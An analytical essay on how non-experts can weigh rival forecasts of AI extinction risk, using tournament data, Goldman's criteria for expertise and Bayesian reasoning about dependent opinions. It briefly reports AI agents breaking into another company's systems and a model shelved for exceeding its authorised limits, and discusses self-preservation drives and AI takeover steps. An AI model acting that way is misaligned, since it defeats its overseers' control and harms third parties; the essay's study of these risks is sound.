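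The Good Judgment exercise is some evidence that estimates made in steps come out low. Multiplying the panel's estimates for the six steps gives 0.2%, a fifth of the 1% it gave overall. That gap is a reason not to treat the product as the panel's real opinion. It doesn't prove the panel was inconsistent, because the product of a group's medians need not equal the median of its members' overall estimates.

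### How much depends on whether powerful AI arrives

The survey after the tournament suggests that the groups disagreed mainly about what happens after AGI arrives. Among the participants who answered it, the AI domain experts' median forecast for extinction by 2100 had been about nine times the superforecasters', and it was still six times as high when both groups assumed AGI by 2070. This conclusion is subject to the doubt about how participants read the question that assumed AGI. If the groups had disagreed mainly about AGI's arrival, machine learning researchers would be the natural people to consult.

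The question of when AI will arrive is less technical than it sounds. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that the tournament's superforecasters gave a 50% chance of "advanced AI" by 2060 but only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. The definitions explain at least some of the difference. The organisers defined advanced AI by a list of capabilities, whereas AGI had to replace human labour or be just as transformative. A system could therefore pass every test on the list without people reorganising the economy around it.

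Economists have a better claim than computer scientists to judge that transition, and AI experts and superforecasters disagreed sharply about it. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director, says that AI experts gave a 25% chance of world output growing by more than 15% in some year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. Yet their dates for advanced AI, 2046 and 2060, were only 14 years apart. In the follow-up survey, participants estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 if such growth occurred by 2070. The median was 3% among the experts and 1% among superforecasters. Those figures are closer than under the AGI assumption, although only 23 experts answered.

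Karger also describes a later study that brought together 22 people, one group worried about AI and the other sceptical. The worried group gave an 88% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in at least 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the sceptics gave 90%. The worried group put the risk by the same date at 25%, while the sceptics put it at 0.1%.

### What each group can claim to know

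Machine learning researchers know how to build and train AI systems, so they are the best of the three groups at judging whether a proposed capability is feasible and whether a safety method works on existing models. They have no special knowledge of how governments behave in a crisis or how a pathogen spreads. Tournament teams arguing about extinction pointed out that about two million people live in the Sahara, and that the world's uncontacted tribes number about ten thousand people, twice the tournament's extinction threshold. Training neural networks doesn't teach researchers whether a hostile AI could reach such people or would try to.

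A sufficiently capable system might find methods of attack that no soldier or biologist has thought of. Its capabilities would then matter more than present knowledge of weapons, which would favour the researchers' claim to expertise. But the researchers have no experience of such a system either, since their expertise comes from existing systems.

AI risk specialists have spent the most time on the question as a whole. They know the proposed routes to catastrophe and the standard objections, and many have thought about how the steps fit together, which specialists in the separate fields rarely do. But taking the risk seriously is partly what defines their field. People who find the arguments weak tend to work on something else, so a high median forecast within the field partly reflects who chose to enter it. Agreement among these specialists is therefore weaker evidence than the same agreement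 would be among people who had taken up the subject for unrelated reasons. This doesn't make their arguments wrong, and specialists in any danger are likely to think it matters.

Superforecasters are good at finding base rates, the frequencies of similar past events, and adjusting them to the case at hand. The tournament's groups agreed where a base rate exists. According to Karger, domain experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 from non-human causes such as asteroids at 0.004%, and superforecasters gave virtually the same figure. They disagreed about AI, which has no comparable record. A forecaster who compares AI with earlier technologies will start from a very low number, since none of them has killed everyone, while one who compares it with the arrival of a more capable species will start much higher. Choosing between these comparisons requires a view about what AI is, and a forecasting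 record gives little help with that. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that even skilled forecasters are limited in anticipating rare or unprecedented events.

Superforecasters have a better claim to expertise on containing an AI. A struggle between an AI and human governments would be a geopolitical event, and superforecasters earned their title largely by forecasting geopolitical questions. How well their skill carries over depends on whether such a struggle would resemble the wars, sanctions and elections they practised on.

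It would help to find people with both forecasting skill and AI expertise. Good Judgment's first round of reviews, in September 2022, came from 21 superforecasters, ten of whom it classed as AI experts. The median overall estimate among those ten was about 0.15%, slightly lower than among the other eleven, but individual answers ranged from practically zero to 15%. The lower median is weak evidence against the idea that superforecasters gave low estimates only because they knew too little about AI. Twenty-one people are too few to settle the question, and the forecasts predate ChatGPT.

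### Contributing to a field and conversing in it

Judging a field may not require being able to work in it. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans develop this idea in *Rethinking Expertise* (2007) by distinguishing contributory from interactional expertise. A contributory expert can do the work of a field, such as running experiments or proving theorems. An interactional expert cannot do this work, but can discuss it with the people who do and follow their disputes as an insider would.

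Collins had spent years among gravitational-wave physicists without doing any of their physics. In a test reported in 2006, he and a gravitational-wave physicist answered the same technical questions, and nine specialists tried to identify the physicist from the answers. Seven could not decide and two picked Collins. He and Evans argue that people acquire this ability through long conversation with practitioners. Reading the literature isn't enough, because papers don't show which results specialists privately discount.

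The distinction helps here because nobody can be a contributory expert in machine learning, epidemiology and international politics at once. The best available judge of the whole question may therefore be someone who can converse in all three. An AI risk specialist might well qualify, and so might a superforecaster who had spent enough time with experts in those fields.

Superforecasters may have met few people who build AI at the tournament. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part and was more worried about AI than most, wrote afterwards that he had noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. He also thought he knew as much about AI risk as any of the experts he dealt with. McCluskey saw only a small fraction of the 169 participants, and Karger says the organisers looked for people doing frontier research in industry, so McCluskey's team may have been unusual.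 If that team was typical, the months superforecasters spent learning to converse with people who study AI risk gave them little chance to learn from people who build AI.

### Do AI researchers know the safety arguments?

A similar question arises about machine learning researchers, who may be contributory experts in their own field but unfamiliar with AI safety. Field (2025) investigated this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, using a survey emailed to 1,090 people. Most had published at NeurIPS, and the rest included about 100 doctoral students and the fellows of an AI safety programme in Cambridge, which also funded the work. Of the 111 people who replied, about two-thirds were academics and a sixth worked in industry, while only about ten were safety researchers.

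Respondents rated their familiarity with four terms from machine learning and four from AI safety. The table shows the share who had never heard of each term or had only heard of it.

| Term | Meaning | Unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | Making AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | Keeping control of systems as they become more capable than people | 58% |
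| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of agents with different goals to seek the same means, such as self-preservation | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Having AI pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% |
| Logistic regression | A basic statistical method for predicting categories | 2% |
| Markov random fields | A family of models for related variables | 41% |
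| Empirical risk minimisation | Training a model by reducing its average error on known examples | 43% |

Field's abstract says that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but his results show that at least 37% had heard of it and 21% knew it well or fairly well. Two-fifths of the sample barely knew Markov random fields, a machine learning term, so some of the unfamiliarity with safety terms is due to specialisation. The safety researchers knew somewhat less than the others about machine learning.

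People who knew the safety terms tended to be more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest. Other associations were weaker. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so each accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other.

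Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the safety literature than from disagreement with it. His data fit the opposite explanation equally well, since people who already find the risk plausible have more reason to read about it. Field also randomly assigned each respondent one of four short passages, three of them warnings about advanced technology and the fourth an ordinary news article about AI, and asked for their opinions before and after. Opinions barely changed, and the differences between passages were not statistically significant. A five-minute reading is a weak test, and only 87 people got that far, but the results don't support the idea that reading the arguments would persuade sceptics.

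A researcher can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. Although 63% of respondents were unfamiliar with the term "instrumental convergence", 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control. The respondents chose to take part, so they were probably more interested in AI safety than their colleagues, and researchers in general may know its vocabulary even less well.

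In Collins and Evans's terms, the survey suggests that many machine learning researchers are not interactional experts in AI safety. Whether that should reduce their influence depends on how much the safety literature has got right. An astronomer who cannot define astrological terms can judge just as well whether the planets affect our careers. Researchers who have never heard of instrumental convergence will seem uninformed to someone who thinks it is a discovery, but not to someone who thinks it is speculation.

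### Giving each step to a different group

An official could try to avoid choosing one group by asking machine learning researchers about arrival and conflict, political scientists and superforecasters about containment, and biologists and military analysts about lethality. This would keep people from being treated as authorities on steps outside their field, but each step depends on the answers to the earlier ones. A biologist needs to know what an AI can do before she can say whether it could kill nearly everyone. Her estimate will be far higher if she assumes a system that designs and releases dozens of new pathogens at once than if she assumes a very good laboratory assistant. The machine learning researchers would have to tell her which to assume, but they disagree about which assumption is right.

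## Do credentials, numbers or freedom from bias show whom to trust?

An official who divides the question among specialists still has to decide which machine learning researchers to believe. The official can use three of the kinds of evidence on Goldman's list without knowing anything about AI: the honours people hold, how many colleagues agree with them, and what they gain if others believe them. Most of us rely on all three when we choose a surgeon or a builder, often with good results.

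### Credentials

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for their work on the neural networks behind today's AI. Hinton and Bengio now warn of catastrophe from AI. In October 2025 both signed the *Statement on Superintelligence*, an open letter calling for a ban on developing AI far more capable than people until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it.

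LeCun thinks such fears are greatly exaggerated. In August 2025 Hinton suggested giving very capable systems something like maternal instincts, so that they would protect people. LeCun replied that this was a simplified version of his own long-standing proposal to build systems that can only pursue the goals people set, within fixed guardrails. In September 2026 the French outlet Alliancy reported his view that large language models will not lead to human-level intelligence.

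These men disagree partly about how hard a future engineering problem will be, and a prize for solving earlier problems doesn't settle that. Goldman explains why by treating credentials as a form of agreement. Authorities certify a trainee when they judge that she has mastered the methods they consider fundamental and accepts what they take to be the basic facts. A credential is therefore only as reliable as the certifiers' own knowledge. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued in 1994 that the expertise of mental health professionals was very doubtful despite their many qualifications.

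The people who certify expertise in neural network research know a great deal, because methods that don't work soon fail publicly. Nobody has put methods for predicting whether AI will kill most of humanity to that kind of test, so nobody can certify that Hinton or LeCun has mastered one. Hinton's share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics doesn't show which of them to trust on this question, since it honours the same early work on neural networks.

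The title of superforecaster differs from other credentials because people earn it through accurate forecasts rather than their colleagues' approval. But it doesn't help much in choosing which of the tournament's groups to trust, since superforecasters and domain experts performed about equally well overall on 38 near-term questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

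### What another person's agreement is worth

Two of the three laureates are worried, but Goldman objects to novices simply going by the count. He describes a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. However reliable the guru is, the agreement of a thousand followers adds no evidence for his opinion, because they would have agreed with him whether he was right or wrong.

The formal version uses Bayes' rule, under which evidence supports a hypothesis to the extent that it is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Call the hypothesis H and the experts X and Y. The strength of the evidence from their agreement is the product of two ratios:

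[P(X agrees | H true) / P(X agrees | H false)] × [P(Y agrees | X agrees, H true) / P(Y agrees | X agrees, H false)]

The left ratio is the value of X's opinion alone, and the right ratio is what Y's opinion adds. Experts on AI risk usually give probabilities, so H has to be a claim they can be right or wrong about now, such as "the main arguments for a substantial risk are sound".

Suppose that X is twice as likely to accept H if H is true as if H is false. X's acceptance of H is then evidence that favors H by 2 to 1. The table uses invented numbers to show how much evidence nine more people can add, and how far the total would change the view of someone who initially gave H a 1% chance.

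| Who accepts H | Calculation | Strength of evidence | 1% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert | 2 | 2 to 1 | 2% |
| Ten independent experts | 2¹⁰ | about 1,000 to 1 | 91% |
| One expert and nine pure followers | 2 × 1⁹ | 2 to 1 | 2% |
| One expert and nine partial followers | 2 × (0.8/0.7)⁹ | about 6.7 to 1 | 6% |

Each partial follower agrees with the expert 80% of the time when the expert is right and 70% of the time when the expert is wrong, regardless of how many others have agreed. If the followers also copied each other, their agreement would add less evidence that the expert is right.

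Ten people who agree can provide very strong evidence or hardly any, depending on how they came to agree. Three independent experts, with odds of 8 to 1, outweigh an expert with nine partial followers. Goldman similarly argues that even if creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, a novice who knew how each group forms its beliefs would not be justified in siding with the creationists.

Even a follower who agrees with X only 40% of the time adds no evidence if that rate is the same whether X is right or wrong. Y's agreement is valuable because Y might have caught X's mistake. Y might reach H by a separate route, as when two laboratories run different experiments. Or Y might listen to X's reasons, look for objections that X missed, and accept H only after answering them.

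Barnett's *Belief Dependence* gives an example that fits the formula. A student copies a classmate's answer to a logic problem but checks it first, with a 50% chance of finding and correcting any mistake. If he never changes a correct answer, he agrees every time she is right and half the time when she is wrong. His agreement therefore supports her answer by 1/0.5, or 2 to 1, as strongly as the opinion of another independent expert in the table, even though he started from her work.

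Novices rarely know whether an expert is a critical reader or a follower. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that, without evidence of a link between two experts, a novice may presume there is none. Goldman finds this highly questionable, because people in the same field often share an influence, even if neither has influenced the other.

### Followers who choose well

The philosopher David Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, replies that Goldman's principle about followers is not true in general, because some followers have chosen whom to follow and their choice can be informative. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, explain his argument with a weather forecast. People who repeat a meteorologist's forecast may know nothing about the weather but be good judges of meteorologists, having noticed that she is usually right. A stranger can learn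 something from them even though they would repeat today's forecast whether or not it was correct.

Suppose the stranger thinks the meteorologist is equally likely to be good, with 80% of her forecasts correct, or useless, with 50% correct. He should expect her to be right 65% of the time, so her forecast supports her prediction by about 1.9 to 1. He then meets a resident who follows her, and he knows that residents are twice as likely to follow a good forecaster as a useless one. The chance that she is good rises to two-thirds, her expected accuracy rises to 70%, and the ratio rises to 2.3 to 1. Meeting more residents who follow her would raise the ratio further, but never above 4 to 1, the ratio if he knew she was good. In Goldman's version, the listener has already decided how reliable the guru is, so he learns nothing more about it from the guru's followers.

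Barnett accepts that followers of this kind can provide evidence, but says that the evidence comes from their favourable judgement of the source. Suppose a student judges his classmate reliable and plans to copy her answers in tomorrow's exam. Anyone who knows this has a reason to trust her answers, and the reason is just as good if he falls ill and misses the exam.

Coady qualifies his defence of relying on the number of experts who hold a view, drawing on economists' work on information cascades. A cascade can occur when people decide one after another and can see what earlier people chose. After a few early choices in the same direction, each newcomer may reasonably disregard her own evidence and make the same choice, and these later choices add no information.

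Coady's reply helps most when followers have been able to check their leader's record. People who follow a prominent AI risk specialist cannot have seen him correctly predict earlier AI catastrophes. They may have noticed that he anticipated the progress of language models, or just that he argues well. Those are reasons to trust him on some of the steps to catastrophe, but the residents have stronger reasons to trust a forecaster whose predictions they can check every morning.

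### Shared reading lists and shared methods

Experts' judgments can also be dependent when no expert follows another. Barnett imagines millions of people who tell a chicken's sex from its strut, using a method that is right 90% of the time and that nobody ever misapplies. If they all say that a particular chicken is male, the chance that it is male is 90%, the same as if only one of them had said so. This is true even if they discovered the method separately and never met. If one person with an equally reliable method, based on head movements, says the chicken is female, the larger number of people who say it is male is no reason to prefer their answer.

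Barnett argues that the weight of agreement among experts depends on whether an observer could have predicted it. AI risk specialists have largely read the same books and papers, and many belong to the same social circles. One tournament participant recalled that about an eighth of their group had followed the steps in Carlsmith's estimate, using their own numbers. If those steps omit a route to disaster, or make disaster look more likely than it is, every estimate that uses them has the same flaw.

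The same argument reduces the weight of the superforecasters' agreement. If most of the 88 who answered the AI questions started from the same comparison with earlier technologies, they may have provided little more evidence than a handful would have. Hinton and Bengio may not be independent either. Both became publicly alarmed in 2023, after the same sudden improvement in language models, and if that improvement misled one, it could easily have misled the other.

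A person's view can depend on a group's views without depending on any one member's. In another of Barnett's examples, a student asks three friends for their answers and adopts the most popular one. She may be more reliable than any of them, but someone who already knows the three answers learns nothing from hers. Similarly, a forecaster who reads all the published estimates and settles near the middle adds little to them. The tournament somewhat encouraged this, since reciprocal scoring paid participants to think about what others would say.

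However, predictable agreement isn't a defect when it comes from both people being right, as when two good chemists agree about the composition of table salt. Barnett's definition of complete independence allows for this. Two people are completely independent if, supposing the claim is true, learning one person's opinion does not change the chance that the other shares it, and the same holds supposing the claim is false. Goldman's formula relies on this conditional independence, in which only the truth of the claim links the two opinions.

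Applying that definition to AI requires an estimate of how often specialists would agree if the arguments for high risk were unsound. A sceptic will expect them to agree nearly as often as they do now, because they would still have read the same books. Someone who finds the arguments convincing will expect less agreement, since careful people would have noticed the flaws by now. Questions that have already resolved could provide some indirect evidence. If AI specialists tend to err in the same direction on them, they probably share misleading sources, and the same test would work for superforecasters. The tournament's near-term questions might be enough for a first attempt.

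Goldman observes that if scientists got their beliefs only from negotiating with each other, as some sociologists seem to think, one scientist's agreement with another would never add any evidence. Some critics might make a similar claim about researchers in fields without decisive experiments. A critic who applied it only to AI risk specialists would have to explain why it does not also apply to superforecasters, who spent months discussing the same untestable question in teams.

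### Who joined and who answered

A group can be honest and still be a biased sample. According to the organisers' report on the 2022 tournament, 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruists try to find the most effective ways of doing good, and many regard AI as one of the greatest dangers to humanity.

A rough calculation shows how much this difference could matter. Suppose that every attendee gave an estimate above their group's median, and that non-attendees in both groups had the same distribution of opinions. The 58% of experts who were non-attendees would then include the entire lower half of the expert group. The expert median would therefore be higher than the estimates of 86% of non-attendees, compared with 55% for the superforecaster median.

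If non-attendees' estimates formed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with about two-thirds of them within a factor of ten of the middle, those two positions would be about nine times apart. The actual medians for AI extinction by 2100 were about eight times apart, so attendance could in principle account for the whole gap, although some attendees must have given low estimates, and the 42% covers experts on every risk, not just the 30 or so AI experts. Publishing separate medians for attendees and non-attendees in each group would show how much of the gap remained.

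Surveys of machine learning researchers have a related problem, because most people don't answer them. The response rate was 17% in 2022 and 10% in December 2024, when 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or permanent disempowerment. If researchers with that level of worry were twice as likely to respond as their colleagues, the true share was about 34%. If they were half as likely, it was about 68%. People are generally more willing to answer questions about something that concerns them, so the true share is more likely below 51% than above it. Paying a random sample of non-respondents enough that most of them answered would give a better estimate.

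Even a perfect sample of AI risk specialists wouldn't show whether they joined the field because they were already worried or became worried by studying it. If many arrived as sceptics and changed their minds, their agreement is better evidence that the arguments are good.

Several kinds of data could help to separate these explanations:

- Researchers could ask people for their estimates when they enter the field and every year afterwards, and keep asking those who leave. Otherwise sceptics who lose interest will drop out of the data, and the field will seem to have persuaded everyone.
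- A training programme with more suitable applicants than places could choose among them by lottery. If those admitted were more worried a few years later than those turned away, studying AI risk would be the likely cause.
- Someone could pay people with no previous interest in AI to study it full time for several months.

The tournament was a weak version of the last experiment. Few superforecasters changed their minds, which counts against the claim that anyone who looks into AI risk will become alarmed. But they had to divide their attention among 59 questions, and they learned much of what they knew from each other.

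Even if studying AI risk makes people more worried, that would not prove the worry is justified, since a seminary may also make its students more devout whether or not its teachings are true. The effect would be more persuasive evidence if people who began as sceptics ended up with much the same estimates as those who began worried.

Selection may also have affected the superforecasters. A talented forecaster who concludes that AI is likely to kill everyone has a strong reason to stop forecasting elections and go to work on AI safety. If some do, the remaining generalists will be less worried on average.

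### Earlier estimates as anchors

The background material for the tournament's AI questions included seven earlier estimates of the risk. Four were exactly 5%, and the others were 10%, 0.05% and a range from 0 to 10%. People who see a number before making an estimate tend to stay close to it, a tendency psychologists call anchoring. The AI experts' median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 3%, so the repeated 5% may have influenced them.

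Both groups had the same material, so anchoring can explain the gap only if it affected the experts more. Superforecasters may be better at resisting anchors, or they may have given the estimates less weight because they noticed that most came from people connected with effective altruism. The anchors could also have kept some estimates down. One participant, who put the risk of extinction at 22%, suspected that others saw Toby Ord's 10% as the alarmist position and were reluctant to go above it.

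If the people who gave the four identical numbers had read one another's work, the list contained much less evidence than it seemed to, because the numbers weren't independent. A future tournament could test for anchoring by showing half its participants a list of mostly 5% estimates and the other half a list of mostly 0.05% estimates.

### Who gains from which answer

Conflicts of interest are often the easiest thing for a novice to discover about an expert. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs. Among studies paid for by non-profit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those paid for by drug companies. He adds that a whole field can have a financial bias. Researchers who compete with neighbouring fields for money may habitually exaggerate the strength of their evidence, and outsiders will find this hard to detect.

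Everyone in the dispute about AI has something to gain, and it is usually possible to describe the incentive as pointing either way.

| Group | Suspected motive for a high estimate | Suspected motive for a low estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory leaders, staff and investors | Danger makes the product sound powerful, and strict rules may keep out smaller rivals | Alarm may lead to regulation, delay sales and lower the value of shares |
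| Funded AI safety organisations | Donors give more to urgent causes | Moderate figures make it easier to work with governments and laboratories |
| Academics in machine learning | Alarm attracts publicity and safety grants | Alarm damages the field's reputation and diverts money from their own research |
| Forecasters | A dramatic warning attracts attention | A sober reputation is valuable, and high numbers can look naive |

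Forecasters have a reputational incentive to give extinction a low probability, even if they seem neutral because few of them earn their living from AI. A forecaster who gives it a 0.4% chance will look sensible if it doesn't happen, and if it does, no one will be alive to criticize her. If she gives it a 30% chance, she will probably end up looking like an alarmist, even if 30% was the right number.

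Comparing the three laureates' interests helps a little. LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence, which is developing alternatives to language models, so he benefits if investors think language models are a dead end. He held similar opinions while at Meta, but Meta had its own reasons to want the public to be relaxed about AI. Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI and relies on donors who take the danger seriously. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks, and has the least obvious financial stake of the three. That gives a novice some reason to trust Hinton's sincerity, but independence from an employer doesn't make him better at forecasting.

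### The warnings of 2026

Warnings from AI companies are harder to interpret because the speakers have strong interests on both sides. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay in which he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's rate of progress, and seeking cooperation between countries. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators.

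The weight of such a warning depends on how likely the speaker would be to give it if there were no serious danger. Suppose an executive expects to lose money by warning people. There might be a 30% chance that he warns them anyway if the danger is serious and a 5% chance if it is not, so his warning should multiply the odds of serious danger by 6. Now suppose that warnings also impress customers and bring convenient regulation. The chances might then be 60% and 50%, and his warning should multiply the odds by only 1.2.

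Amodei's proposals fit both descriptions. A company that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals, but one near the front of the race may do well if everybody slows down together. His call for coordination is therefore weaker evidence of candour than a sacrifice by Anthropic alone would be. Anthropic did commit to outside evaluators without waiting for others, but that is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a product.

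OpenAI seems to have made a larger sacrifice. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September 2026 that the company had shelved the planned release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra after it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. This probably cost OpenAI a lot of money. But OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, in July, and another incident might have cost it even more. The decision is good evidence that OpenAI was worried about how the model would behave, but it doesn't show that anyone there expected the model to threaten humanity.

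The financial sacrifice is sometimes clearer for individual employees. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill all humans. NDTV, an Indian news outlet, reported that he left before his equity had vested, so he apparently gave up money by leaving. That makes his warning hard to read as an advertisement. Publicity can be valuable too, but a cynic would need to identify something worth more to him than the equity.

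A sacrifice like this is better evidence that someone is sincere than that they are right. People have given up careers and fortunes for beliefs that turned out to be false, and a sincere researcher may have relied on the same reading and the same colleagues as everyone else in the field. Most of Coxon's colleagues did not resign, but that isn't strong evidence that they think AI is safe, because they have equity to lose and some of them believe they can reduce the danger from inside.

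Some of the employees Palisade Research interviewed also gave very high estimates of the risk, though several still worked in the industry and stood to gain from its success. It is hard to see a simple commercial motive for saying that your own employer's work has a substantial chance of killing everyone. There are social motives, though, since in some San Francisco circles a low estimate may be more embarrassing than a high one.

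### Suspicion works on every group

Anyone can use these motives to dismiss a group they already disagree with. It is as easy to say that AI developers play down the danger because their profits depend on people feeling safe as it is to say that safety researchers exaggerate it because their jobs depend on it. The same accusation could be made against specialists in nuclear war, pandemics or asteroids. It would apply equally well to a field that was right, since people are also paid to work on real dangers.

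If a motive would have led someone to say the same thing whether or not it was true, the ratio in Goldman's formula is 1, so the statement provides no evidence either way. Showing that safety organisations profit from alarm therefore gives a reason to disregard their estimates, but no new reason to believe that AI is safe. A novice who applied the same standard to every group would be left with whatever she believed before consulting anyone.

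Goldman recommends using information about interests when the rivals really differ. Doing so would require knowing how much each motive affects people's estimates. Researchers could compare former laboratory employees who still own shares with those who have sold them, or academics who take money from AI safety donors with similar ones who don't. If the estimates differed, interests would be a likely cause, but the comparison would not show which side was mistaken. The cancer drug study has the same limitation. Drug companies may have influenced the conclusions, or they may have paid mainly for studies of drugs that already looked promising. Doctors can eventually learn which drugs work from what happens to patients.

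## Do forecasting records show who is more reliable?

The last kind of evidence on Goldman's list is track records, which he thinks may be the best evidence a novice can get about rival experts. To judge a track record, a novice has to know which of the expert's past claims were right. Goldman argues that this is possible because a claim that is hard to assess at one time can be easy to assess at another. When he was writing, only someone with specialist knowledge could say whether there would be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to look up and see. If someone keeps making claims of this kind and keeps turning out to be right, a novice can conclude, without learning any astronomy, that the person must know something other people don't.

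An expert could also be right by luck. Goldman replies that many expert questions have a huge number of possible answers, so a doctor who picks the right medicine out of tens of thousands is unlikely to have guessed. Forecasts of AI catastrophe are harder to check this way because the event either happens or doesn't. A single outcome can't show that a probability of 3% was wrong, so separating skill from luck takes many forecasts.

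Goldman adds that once a record has shown some people to be experts, novices can reasonably trust the people those experts train or recommend. But nobody has a record of forecasting AI catastrophes, so novices have no initial group of proven experts to rely on. The candidates can offer only their records on other questions.

### The first 38 answers

The 2022 tournament included short-range questions partly to find out whether the forecasters who were accurate on them tended to hold a particular view of the long-run risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* summarises the results for the 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025, on subjects including nuclear weapons, bioweapons, carbon capture, renewable energy and AI. The organisers count 172 questions in all, presumably because many of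 the tournament's 59 questions asked about several dates.

The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, and the difference was not statistically significant. If scores follow a bell curve, a random member of the better group would beat a random member of the worse group about 55% of the time. Educated members of the public did much worse, and their typical score would have been at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament's participants. The record is therefore a good reason to prefer either group to the public, but it gives almost no basis for choosing between the two groups.

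Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

These rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not occur. Forecasting records in general can mislead for the same reason. Someone who always predicts no catastrophe will have a perfect record until the first one, even if they have never thought about the subject.

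The Institute also checked whether participants who did well on the 38 questions gave higher or lower estimates of the long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This counts against the suspicion that people who worry about extinction are worse forecasters than people who don't, or the reverse.

A weak link could still exist. With 169 people, chance can easily produce a correlation of 0.15 in either direction, and a score from 38 questions is a noisy measure of a person's skill. A stronger link might appear if only AI questions were counted, but there were too few of those to score each person reliably.

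### The questions about AI

The groups did differ on AI. Four of the questions were about results that AI systems reached sooner than most participants expected. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened. The last column is the experts' figure divided by the superforecasters'.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
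| Score reached on MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% | 2.5 |

The experts were closer on all four questions in the table, though they too thought each outcome less likely than not. If the questions were independent, the ratios could be multiplied together, and the results would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four depended largely on how fast language models would improve after 2022, so someone who expected rapid improvement would have done well on all of them. If the pace of improvement decided all four, the results should count as only one ratio, somewhere between 2 and 4 to 1.

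A lead that small could come from a general tendency to expect technology in one's own field to advance quickly. The climate questions are some evidence of this tendency, since both groups were too optimistic about climate technology and the domain experts were more so. The experts' median forecast for carbon dioxide captured directly from the air in 2024 was 0.60 million tonnes a year, and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. Experts also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram and superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Two fields are too few to tell whether AI specialists understood their subject better than climate specialists understood theirs, or whether both were optimistic and only AI happened to advance quickly.

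Newer forecasts suggest that specialists still underestimate AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports on a LEAP survey from November and December 2025, in which experts forecast AI performance on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems. The median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33%.

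That miss was less serious than it looks. A reader pointed out in a comment that the set contained only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Four earlier models had solved one each, and between them they had solved three different problems. GPT-5.2 did much better than the best earlier model, but it added only two problems to those that some AI system could already solve. Even so, experts and superforecasters have now both underestimated AI progress on several tests, so an official who relies on either group should probably expect AI to improve faster than the group's median forecast.

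Predicting fast progress is a different skill from predicting catastrophe. Progress on benchmarks bears mainly on the first of the four steps to extinction, the arrival of very capable AI, and provides little evidence about the other three. An investor who expected fast progress to make everybody rich would have scored as well on the four questions as a specialist who expected it to kill everybody.

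The superforecasters' errors weaken one reason for their low estimates, the belief that powerful AI is a long way off. But the groups' estimates stayed far apart even when the organisers asked them to assume AGI by 2070, so correcting the superforecasters' view of the speed of progress would probably narrow the gap but leave most of it.

### What survival would prove

The most direct test would be to wait until 2100, but humanity's survival would prove little. Forecasts of 3% and 0.38% for AI extinction imply survival chances of 97% and 99.62%, so survival would favour the lower forecast by 0.9962/0.97, or about 1.03 to 1. An observer who initially thought the two forecasters equally likely to be right would end up 50.7% confident in the lower one. To favour it by 10 to 1, the observer would need to see about 86 independent worlds reach 2100 without an AI extinction.

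The same calculation works for other questions from the tournament.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | If it happens, the experts gain | If it doesn't, the superforecasters gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 to 1 | 1.03 to 1 |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 to 1 | 1.11 to 1 |
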